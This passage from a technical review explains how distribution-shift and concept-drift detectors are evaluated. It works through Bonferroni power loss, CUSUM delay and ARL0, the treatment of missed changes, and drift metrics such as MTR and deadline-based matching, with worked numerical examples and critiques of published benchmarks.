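The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each daily test has to run at a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. The alarm then requires a distance of 3.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. With 196 photographs a day, the power against a shift of 0.2 drops from 80% to 16%, and getting back to 80% takes about 540 photographs a day. (A lasting shift gets another chance to trigger the alarm each day, so the loss is less severe than 16% suggests.)

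Some engineers instead keep adding data and retest everything collected so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a bound meant to fail 10% of the time. The bound stayed within 10% when checked once, but under continuous checking the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%. Bonferroni corrections lost a lot of power because they don't account for the overlap between successive samples. Sequential procedures, which are scored by ARL0 and detection delay, are designed for this kind of repeated testing.

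Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms of several detectors over 30 simulated days of census data without drift. One was the population stability index (PSI), which compares how two sets of data are distributed across ten bins and, by industry custom, raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 with 150, and on none with 300. False alarms fall as records increase because the threshold is fixed, while chance alone gives the index an average of roughly 9/*m* for *m* records. That average is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the threshold, and 0.03 for 300.

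The published counts for three other tests are identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, so they don't support Singh's further conclusion that the correction greatly reduces those tests' false alarms.

### The comparison that others copied

Several later studies borrow their design from Rabanser and colleagues, who applied ten types of shift to two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial changes, and the removal of images of one class. Most affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. They estimated a test's power as the share of shifted batches it detected at significance level 0.05, averaged over five random splits of the data, and called this detection accuracy.

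The best method tested the classifier's output probabilities one class at a time, with a Bonferroni correction across classes. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that such simple tests did about as well as a single test on all dimensions. A popular alternative, a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, did badly with small batches. With 100 images, it detected 21% of shifts, while the best method detected 47%.

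| Batch size | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

These figures for the best method are averages over all the shifts. At 1,000 images its average power was 0.70, but it detected faint noise only 10% of the time and some combined shifts every time. A benchmark with more faint noise would have given the same test a lower score. The figure for each type of shift and batch size is also rough, because it comes from only 30 tests (two datasets, three fractions and five splits). If the measured power is 0.40, the true power could easily be 0.25 or 0.55.

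In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of this benchmark with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05. They then injected drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that compares all columns together, had a TPR of 80.4% and an FPR of 3.2% for the stronger drifts. Testing each column separately gave a TPR and an FPR of 100%, because columns resembling row identifiers differed between the samples whether or not there was drift. Ranking by TPR alone would have put the separate tests ahead of MMD, even though they could not distinguish drift from no drift.

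A test can also have the opposite problem and raise fewer false alarms than its level allows. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, point out that a two-class classifier outputs two probabilities that always sum to one, so testing both repeats the same test. A Bonferroni correction still halves the level, which needlessly reduces the test's power. They therefore ran each test on 100 random splits of unshifted data and set its level at the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values. This gives the tests similar false-alarm rates, so their power can be compared fairly.

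Their main score is less convincing. A detector gets 5 points if it detects a shift with 10 samples, 4 if it needs 100, and so on down to 0 if it fails even with 2,000. They count a shift as detected when the average p-value over five runs is below the significance level. Four runs at 0.001 and one at 0.30 average 0.061, so a detector that found the shift in four of five runs would be scored as missing it.

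### Window size and waiting time

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested open-source detectors that might run on a drone. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and took the shifted data from two others. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of those two. They ran the detectors on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs.

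Detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test already had a high rate at a window size of 16, while a test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows and improved as they grew. The detection rate is calculated only on shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

Larger windows also delay the alarm, since they take longer to fill and process. Almansour and Tonguz measured only processing time, because filling time depends on the camera. At one photograph per second, a window of 64 photographs takes 48 seconds longer to fill than one of 16, which could matter far more than the choice of software.

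They also scored detectors on single photographs, with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Such weak evidence adds up quickly over a window. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.73 means the average score has moved by 0.87 standard deviations. By the power formula, a test on just 16 photographs would detect that shift 93% of the time. But if only a tenth of the photographs were shifted, the average would move by about 0.09 standard deviations, and the test would need roughly a thousand photographs.

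### AUROC over windows

Another way to score these detectors is to treat each window as one case, rank shifted and unshifted windows by p-value, and compute AUROC as for single inputs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did this for windows of 10 to 1,000 images, with unshifted windows as the positives. For one classifier, the best method from the earlier comparison had these average AUROCs:

| Window size | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
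|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 61% | 87% | 89% | 94% | 100% |

An AUROC over windows therefore means little without the window size. It also doesn't measure whether the test's false alarm rate stays within the chosen significance level, and controlling that rate is the main reason to use a statistical test.

For example, with 196 photographs and a shift of 0.2, the brightness test has an AUROC of 0.95, but its power is 80% at the usual significance level and 16% at the level corrected for a year of daily tests. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report an AUROC of 89% at a window size of 100, with an FPR95 of 29%, meaning that 29% of shifted windows pass as normal.

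Scoring whole windows also leaves few cases, since ten thousand photographs make only ten separate windows of 1,000. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 15 random splits, each with 1,000 images to draw windows from. Their detection error is usually about half their FPR95, but the formula gives 2.5 points more than half when the TPR is exactly 95%. The 2.5 points are probably missing because there were so few unshifted windows that accepting at least 95% meant accepting all of them.

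### Shifts that do no harm

A test can correctly detect a shift that does no harm to a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their method detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The method also detected a harmless shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

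Both alarms correctly signal that the distribution changed, but they are false alarms if the goal is to detect when the model gets worse. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that engineers track shifts because labels are late or missing, but that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model.

One response is to change the null hypothesis from "the new data are the same" to "the new data are not substantially worse". Such a test gives every input a score for how worrying it is, such as the model's uncertainty, and raises an alarm only if the new batch has too many high scores. Its reliability depends on how well the score identifies inputs the model gets wrong. If the score were distance from the training data, for example, the test would miss a batch full of familiar dishes that the classifier confuses.

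Podkopaev and Ramdas test the model's risk directly. Their null hypothesis is

risk on new data ≤ risk on original data + tolerance,

where risk is the average loss, for example the error rate. They compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk and a lower one on the new risk, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check after every label and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

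Suppose the food app has an error rate of 10% on 1,000 held-out photographs, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the engineer tolerates an increase of 5 points. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new error rate passes 17.5%, which is the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the true error rate settles at 16%, it has risen by more than the engineer tolerates, but the test will probably never detect it. More held-out data would narrow the gap between the 15% the engineer tolerates and the 17.5% needed for an alarm.

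On corrupted MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. The method needs true labels for some of the new data. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a second model to estimate the errors. The alarm then depends on how accurately the second model estimates errors on the shifted data.

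### Counting alarms on harmless shifts as false

When only harmful shifts count, the power curve should be plotted against the increase in risk rather than the amount of noise or rotation. An alarm is false if the increase in risk is below the tolerance, however large the change in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related procedure falls as the harm grows, so the procedure is slowest to detect shifts just beyond the tolerance.

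The new definition can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested detectors on batches of 128 cases from 14 shifted datasets. They called a shift harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which was true of seven. Their own detector, CALD, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a few labelled examples. If the model can do both easily, the batch has probably shifted. Averaging the published rates for three detectors, each set to an FPR of 5% on unshifted batches, gives:

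| Detector | Alarms, all 14 shifts | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Largest probability | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| CALD (with the model TabICL) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

MMD is the best of the three at detecting shifts of any kind. It is the worst if alarms on harmless shifts count as false, because it catches no more harmful shifts than the others and raises far more false alarms. On one dataset, it raised an alarm on every batch even though the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

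CALD's advantage over the old largest-probability detector is smaller and may be partly due to tuning. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which an engineer wouldn't have, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. They also argue that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate shifts that lower accuracy from shifts that don't, because it responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes.

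The results also depend on how large a drop in accuracy counts as harmful. The limit of 4.8 points comes from a statistical bound for the sample size, not from what users would tolerate. With a limit of 4 points, two more datasets, with drops of 4.4 and 4.5 points, would count as harmful. CALD always raised an alarm on the first and almost never on the second, so its average detection rate for harmful shifts would fall from 0.95 to 0.86 without any change in its alarms.

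## How is detection delay measured, and what must be reported with it?

Detection delay is the time a detector takes to raise an alarm after a change in a stream of data. It is easy to measure in a simulation, because the experimenter knows when the change happened. But a program can achieve a short delay without detecting anything. If the stream consists of photographs, a program that raises an alarm at every photograph has the shortest possible delay. A timer that goes off every 100 photographs, without examining any of them, has an average delay of about 50 photographs.

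A delay therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. The usual measure is the average run length to false alarm (ARL0), the mean number of observations until the first alarm when nothing has changed. The program that always raises an alarm has an ARL0 of 1, and the timer has one of 100. A daily batch test at a significance level of 0.05 has an ARL0 of 20 days.

### CUSUM by hand

*Continuous inspection schemes* (Page, 1954) introduced the CUSUM procedure. For each observation *x*, the procedure adds log[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)], the log-ratio of the new density to the old one, to a statistic *W*, and sets *W* to zero if the sum is negative.

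Suppose the brightness of the food app's photographs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the fourth photograph, new camera software on a popular phone raises the mean to 1. For these two distributions, the logarithm simplifies to *x* − 0.5, so photographs brighter than 0.5 raise *W* and darker ones lower it. The threshold is 4.

| Photograph | Brightness *x* | *x* − 0.5 | *W* |
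|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the ninth photograph, so the delay is 5. No single photograph is remarkable, since even a brightness of 2.1 or more turns up about once in 56 normal photographs. CUSUM raises the alarm because several fairly bright photographs came close together. Without the reset to zero, a long normal period would push *W* far below zero, and *W* would have to climb back after the change, delaying the alarm.

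A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and delays longer. The statistician David Siegmund worked out an accurate approximation for both, which gives these values for the brightness example:

| Threshold | ARL0 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16.3 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than fifty times rarer. If an engineer compares one detector at a threshold of 4 with another at 8, the difference in their results comes mostly from the thresholds.

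A single run gives little information about either quantity. In the run by Xie and colleagues, CUSUM took 60 observations to detect the change, but Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of about 250 for that set-up if *W* is zero when the change occurs.

### Average and worst-case delay

The delay also depends on the value of *W* when the change occurs. With an ARL0 of 10,000 (a threshold of 7.35), CUSUM detects the change after about 15 photographs if *W* is at zero, but after about 10 if *W* has already risen to 3.

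Let ν be the last observation before the change and τ the observation that triggers the alarm. The simplest summary is the average of τ − ν over runs without an earlier alarm, with the change at times that the experimenter picks. The result depends on those times. Two definitions remove the choice by taking the worst case:

- Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, takes the worst ν and also the worst sequence of observations before the change.
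- Pollak (1985), in *Optimal detection of a change in distribution*, takes the worst ν but averages over the earlier observations, given that they caused no alarm. In symbols, this is the largest value over ν of E[τ − ν | τ > ν].

Lorden's delay is never shorter than Pollak's. For CUSUM the two are equal, because detection is slowest when *W* is 0 at the change, and *W* starts at 0. An experimenter can therefore measure CUSUM's worst-case delay by putting the change before the first observation. For other detectors, a change at that point can give the shortest delay.

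### The shortest delay for a given ARL0

After the change, *W* rises by the average of log[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)] per observation. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new distribution and the old one, a measure of how different they are. A threshold of ln(ARL0) is high enough to guarantee the desired ARL0, and dividing the height by the speed gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / KL.

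Lorden proved that when ARL0 is large, no procedure can have a worst-case delay much below the value this formula gives, so any detector can be compared against it.

If the mean moves by δ standard deviations, each observation *x* adds δ*x* − δ²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio. The average of *x* is δ after the change, so KL = δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. With an ARL0 of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.21, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 observations. A shift half as large has a KL divergence of 0.125 and a delay of about 74 observations.

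| ARL0 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 92 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 5 observations to the delay for the large shift and 18 for the small one. A benchmark's average delay therefore depends heavily on how large its shifts are.

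The formula is a first approximation that overestimates the delay. Siegmund's version gives delays of about 15 and 49 at an ARL0 of 10,000, because thresholds of 7.4 and 6.6 are already high enough to reach that ARL0. Both calculations assume that the engineer knows the distributions before and after the change. Engineers rarely know the second one, so real detectors usually take longer.

### Controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm

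A detector with an ARL0 of 10,000 can raise a false alarm well before 10,000 observations. CUSUM's waiting time until a false alarm is roughly exponential, so the chance of a false alarm is about 10% within the first 1,000 observations and 63% within the first 10,000, and it approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

ARL0 is an average, so it can also hide a bad detector. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm after 100 observations in nine deployments out of ten, and after 100,000 in the tenth. Its ARL0 is 10,090. The probability of a false alarm within a stated period, such as a month of normal traffic, would show how common early false alarms are.

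A stricter alternative is to limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long the detector runs. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain how to do this with betting. Their monitor ranks each new score against a fixed set of reference scores. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks will lean high or low. If nothing has changed, no bet makes money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises its alarm when the gambler gets there. (The reference scores are only a sample, so each bet pays a small penalty to cover the error, and the guarantee holds only if the sample is not too unusual.)

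This guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. The 5% must be spread over an unlimited time, so little of it is available for any one period, and the detector needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector that knows both distributions. Under ARL0 control, CUSUM's worst-case delay does not depend on when the change occurs.

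ARL0 suits a monitor that someone can check and restart after a false alarm. If an alarm would take a product off the market, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm may be worth the extra delay.

### Monitors that slow down while nothing happens

Liu and colleagues compared their monitor with one that Shaer and colleagues published in 2026. The earlier monitor works like a gambler who keeps losing small bets until the change and then has to win the money back. The new one divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, so one who begins just after the change has no losses to recover.

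In a simulation where the scores rose by one standard deviation, the earlier monitor's median delay was 24 observations when the change came at the very start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The new monitor's delay grew by only 2 to 4 observations each time the normal period before the change became 2.7 times as long. After the longest normal period, the new monitor detected 90% of the changes within 72 observations, while the earlier monitor took 245 to detect as many.

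The pattern was similar on photographs corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions. The score here was an image classifier's uncertainty. With 1,000 reference photographs and 8,000 clean photographs before the change, the median delay was 51 for the new monitor and 245 for the earlier one. With only 125 clean photographs before the change, the earlier monitor was faster. In the simulation, all the monitors were about equally fast when the change came at the start, so a benchmark that tested only immediate changes would have shown almost no difference between them.

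These delays are medians, with a missed change counted as an infinite delay. Liu and colleagues left out runs with a false alarm before the change, which made little difference because nearly every method kept its false-alarm rate below 5%. Only an older type of monitor exceeded that, with a rate of 10% in one setting.

### Three ways to treat missed changes

Most detectors miss some changes, at least within the length of the test, and the experimenter has to decide what delay to assign to each missed change. Suppose detectors E, F and G have the same ARL0, and each is run on five streams that continue for 500 observations after the change.

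| Run | Delay, E | Delay, F | Delay, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | missed | 70 | 20 |
| 4 | missed | 80 | 30 |
| 5 | missed | 80 | missed |

Three common treatments produce three different winners:

| Treatment of missed changes | E | F | G | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left out, mean of the rest | 6 | 70 | 19 | E |
| set to 500, mean of all | 302 | 70 | 115 | F |
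| counted as infinite, median of all | infinite | 70 | 20 | G |

E has a low mean delay because it detected only the two easiest changes and the mean excludes the ones it missed. If E had also detected a third change after 100 observations, its mean would have risen from 6 to 37, making it look worse for detecting more.

Treating each missed change as detected at the end of the run avoids this, but the mean then depends on how long the experimenter recorded. If the streams had continued for only 200 observations, G's mean would be 55 and G would beat F.

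The median delay doesn't depend on the length of the run as long as the detector finds more than half of the changes before the run ends. But it is insensitive to the slowest cases. G's median would still be 20 if it had also missed the change in run 4, so a report of the median needs to include the share of changes detected.

A better option is to report the share of changes that the detector finds within each of several deadlines. Within 50 observations, E finds 40% of the changes, F finds none and G finds 80%. Within 100, F finds all of them, while E and G remain at 40% and 80%. An engineer can choose the deadline that matters for the application, and nobody has to invent a delay for missed changes. Liu and colleagues plot this share against the deadline in addition to reporting their medians.

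### Runs with an alarm before the change

Leaving out runs with an early false alarm can distort results as much as leaving out missed changes. Leong (2026) provides an example in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Safety classifiers score how harmful each prompt to a language model looks. Leong gave four of them 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. A detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the scores in a sliding window of 100 or 200 prompts with the first scores of the stream.

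The detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. But in 68 runs the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the detector also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a change. Leong excluded the 106 runs with either or both problems and calculated delays from the other 694. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger one.

In the remaining runs, the delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift:

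| Classifier | Delay, paraphrased requests | Delay, adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard | 69.6 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 27.7 |

(An adversarial suffix is a string of characters that an attacker optimizes to fool a classifier, here DeBERTa.) Such combinations explained 18.6% of the variance in delay. When Leong filled in delays for the excluded runs instead of dropping them, the figure fell to 2–3%. Exclusions were most common for adversarial suffixes with DeBERTa and Llama Guard, so the excluded runs were not a random sample. The large differences in the table, such as Llama Guard's slow reaction to paraphrases, may well be real. But how much these combinations matter overall depends on how one treats runs that never produced a valid delay.

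The study's false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged 500-prompt streams on which the detector raised an alarm. It ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with 100,000 prompts a day handles 200 such streams, so at these rates it would get between 4 and 19 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because the detector ignored alarms in the first 200 or 400 prompts of each stream while its window filled, and some of the unchanged prompts were also used to set the threshold. On a mixture of harmless prompts from several sources, which is closer to real traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong set a new threshold.

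The share of changes detected also depends on the length of the streams used to set the threshold. In another test, Leong gradually replaced 15% of the prompts with shifted ones. The KS detector caught 57% of these changes with a threshold set on normal streams of 500 prompts, but 37% with a threshold set on streams of 800. A longer stream has more chances for a false alarm, so it requires a higher threshold.

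Leong also compared the KS detector with CUSUM in a simulation with weak but lasting contamination. When 12% of the scores came from the shifted distribution, CUSUM detected every change, with a delay of 88 observations. The KS detector found 55% of the changes, with a delay of 1,421. If that delay excludes the missed changes, counting each of them as 5,000 observations, the length of the run, would raise it to about 3,000. An advantage for CUSUM is plausible because it accumulates evidence, while the KS detector's sliding window discards old evidence. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was also slightly lower (6% against 8%). But the simulation used only 20 changed streams per setting, and every detector started exactly when the contamination did.

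### Window AUROC and delay

Many papers score a monitor by its AUROC over windows of data, which ignores time. If the windows are independent and the detector tests each one separately, ARL0 is 1/FPR and the average delay is 1/TPR, both counted in windows. An ARL0 of 100 windows therefore corresponds to an FPR of 1%. A detector that flags half of the shifted windows at that FPR takes two windows on average to detect the shift. A detector whose TPR is zero at that FPR never detects it, even if its AUROC is 0.95.

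*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) reports both AUROC and delay for detectors of changes in text embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent texts. The change altered the shape of the cloud of vectors but not its mean or covariance. Three of the detectors use persistent homology, a method that summarizes the clusters and holes in a cloud of points. Another uses kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Kaleche aimed for an ARL0 of 100 windows and watched 25 streams for 20 windows after the change.

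| Detector | AUROC over windows | Median delay in windows | Streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, first landscape | 0.75 | no alarm | 40% |
| Persistence, landscape with robust weighting | 0.53 | no alarm | 0% |
| Total persistence | 0.99 | 1 | 100% |
| Kurtosis | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |

Kaleche concludes that AUROC per window is the wrong metric for a monitor. In this table, AUROC ranks the detectors in the same order as the share of streams with an alarm. But the detector with an AUROC of 0.75, which sounds usable, raised no alarm in most streams. At an FPR of 1%, it caught none of the shifted windows. Kaleche records a missed change as a delay of 21 windows, one more than the length of the test. This has the same effect on a median as infinity, but in a table it could be mistaken for a real delay.

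The experiment also shows how hard it is to set an ARL0 accurately. Total persistence had a TPR of 0.75 at an FPR of 1%, so at an ARL0 of 100 it should have caught the change in the first window in about 19 of the 25 streams, but it did so in all 25. The first landscape should have caught almost nothing. Both results suggest that the real ARL0 was below 100. Kaleche set the thresholds on 120 normal windows. An ARL0 of 100 means about one false alarm in that many windows, which is too few to estimate a rate.

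### Mean Time Ratio

Research on concept drift has its own metrics, which Bifet popularized in 2017:

- *mean time to detection* (MTD), the average delay over the drifts that the detector found;
- *mean time between false alarms* (MTFA), the average distance between consecutive false alarms;
- *missed detection rate* (MDR), the share of drifts that it missed.

The *Mean Time Ratio* combines the three:

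MTR = (MTFA / MTD) × (1 − MDR).

A higher ratio is better. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* how unstable this ratio is. They ran three drift detectors on the same artificial stream, in which the rule for assigning labels gradually changes. All three detectors monitor a classifier's errors, so the researchers repeated the test with three classifiers.

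| Detector | MTR, naive Bayes | MTR, Hoeffding tree | MTR, adaptive Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

Ranked by MTR, DDM is the best detector with the naive Bayes classifier and by far the worst with the Hoeffding tree. Even its top ranking with naive Bayes is doubtful, because it missed 70% of the drifts and took 2,689 observations on average to find the others, while ADWIN missed 40% and took 518. DDM has the higher MTR because its false alarms were about 238,000 observations apart, compared with about 9,700 for ADWIN.

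Such cautious detectors score well on MTR because ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold, while delay grows only linearly. In the brightness example, ARL0 divided by the average delay is about 40 at a threshold of 4 and about 1,200 at a threshold of 8. Even if the higher threshold made CUSUM miss 90% of the changes, MTR would still be about 120, three times its value at the lower threshold. An engineer who chose the threshold by MTR would therefore keep raising it until the detector missed almost every change.

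MTFA and MTR are undefined when there are fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector gets no score on either. Cerqueira and colleagues add that MTFA and MTD depend on the stream's length and the spacing of the drifts, so averaging them over datasets makes little sense.

### Classifier accuracy as a substitute

Real streams seldom come with a list of their drifts, so many researchers retrain a classifier after each alarm and use its accuracy to measure the detector's quality. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, collects arguments against this. The most damaging is Bifet's finding that retraining at fixed intervals, without detecting anything, gave better accuracy than any drift detector he tested. In other studies, frequent retraining made classifiers lose useful knowledge, so accuracy fell even though the detector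 had been right about the drifts. Accuracy therefore depends on how well the classifier copes with retraining as well as on when the alarms occur.

Accuracy can also change even if the classifier recognizes each class as well as before. Suppose the food app mislabels 20% of desserts and 5% of other dishes. If desserts go from a tenth of the uploads to half, its overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, although the rate for each kind of dish stays the same. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that such a change can trigger detectors that monitor the error rate, including ADWIN and DDM. They propose monitoring recall and specificity instead, which don't depend on how common each class is. The original alarm is false for a benchmark that counts only changes in *p*(*y*|*x*), but correct if the purpose is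 to detect when the app's users see more wrong labels.

Komorniczak also examines metrics that compare alarm times and drift times without a deadline. *D1* is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, *D2* is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm, and *R* compares the number of drifts with the number of alarms. For a drift at observation 10,000 and alarms at 9,700, 10,120 and 10,300, D1 is 240 and D2 is 120. A missed drift still counts in D2, since its distance to the nearest alarm is included in the average. Constant alarms give a perfect D2, so it should be reported with D1 or R. An alarm 10 observations before a sudden drift also gets a better D2 than one 50 observations after it, although the early alarm can only be a coincidence.

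Komorniczak calculated eight drift metrics for randomly placed drifts and alarms and found correlations of at most about 0.5 between them, so no single metric can stand in for the rest. (With real detectors, which don't raise alarms at random, the correlations may be different.)

### Matching alarms to changes

The alternative to D1 and D2 is a deadline. The two drift frameworks from 2026, by Cerqueira et al. and Iovine et al., both count an alarm as correct if it falls within a set window around the change, but they treat repeated alarms differently. Suppose a stream of 20,000 observations changes suddenly at observation 10,000, and the deadline is 500 observations. The detector raises alarms at 4,400, 9,700, 10,120 and 10,300.

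| | Cerqueira and colleagues | Iovine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at 4,400 and 9,700 | false | false |
| Alarm at 10,120 | correct | correct |
| Alarm at 10,300 | also correct | repeated, not counted |
| Share of counted alarms that are correct | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| Share of changes detected | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Delay divided by the deadline | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "False alarm rate" | 0.1 per 1,000 observations | 2/3 |

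Counting repeated alarms as correct rewards detectors that raise more alarms for the same change. If a detector finds one of ten changes but raises nine alarms for it, its recall under the first framework is 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, while its episode recall is only 10%. Repeated alarms can still raise F1, the main score of Cerqueira and colleagues, because it combines precision with ordinary recall rather than episode recall.

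The two false alarm rates in the table are different quantities with the same name. Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit of time, which is closely related to ARL0. Iovine and colleagues use the share of counted alarms that are false, which depends on how often changes occur, just as precision depends on prevalence. If a detector finds every change and raises a false alarm every 5,000 observations, this share is about 2/3 with one change per 10,000 observations and about 1/6 with one per 1,000. Komorniczak uses the same name for the inverse of MTFA, and Leong uses it for the share of unchanged streams with an alarm.

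The frameworks also differ on gradual drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues count the deadline from the end of the drift, whereas Iovine and colleagues count it from the beginning. If a drift takes 1,000 observations and the deadline is 500, an alarm 700 observations after the drift begins is correct in the first framework and false in the second. Cerqueira and colleagues still measure the delay from the beginning of the drift and divide it by the deadline. For this drift the result can reach 3, although they describe it as lying between 0 and 1.

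Under either framework, a detector can be credited with detections that happen by chance. A detector that ignores the data and raises random alarms with an ARL0 of 1,000 has a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm in any window of 500 observations. Papers should therefore report both the share of changes detected and the share that random alarms at the same rate would catch.

Iovine and colleagues multiply their three measures into one score:

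*M*₁ = (share of changes detected) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − delay/deadline).

The detector in the table scores 1 × 1/3 × 0.76, or 0.25. Unlike MTR, this score always lies between 0 and 1, and a detector that constantly raises alarms scores near zero if the stream has long quiet periods. However, a detector that finds every change exactly at the deadline scores zero, the same as one that finds nothing.

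Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 streams. Every detector monitored the errors of the same simple classifier, so that the choice of classifier would not decide the result. They ran the classifier with nine settings for its memory and resolution. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but was also among the most prone to false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but were slow.

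Different thresholds would produce this pattern even if all the detectors were equally good. Iovine and colleagues left every detector at its default settings, so the differences in delay partly reflect how readily each detector raises an alarm by default. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on a seventh. This tuning improved most of the detectors and accounts for much of STEPD's strong result. But they tuned for F1, which also leaves the detectors with different false-alarm rates. Neither study shows which detector would be fastest if all of them raised false alarms equally often.

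## How are anomalies that last over a stretch of time scored?

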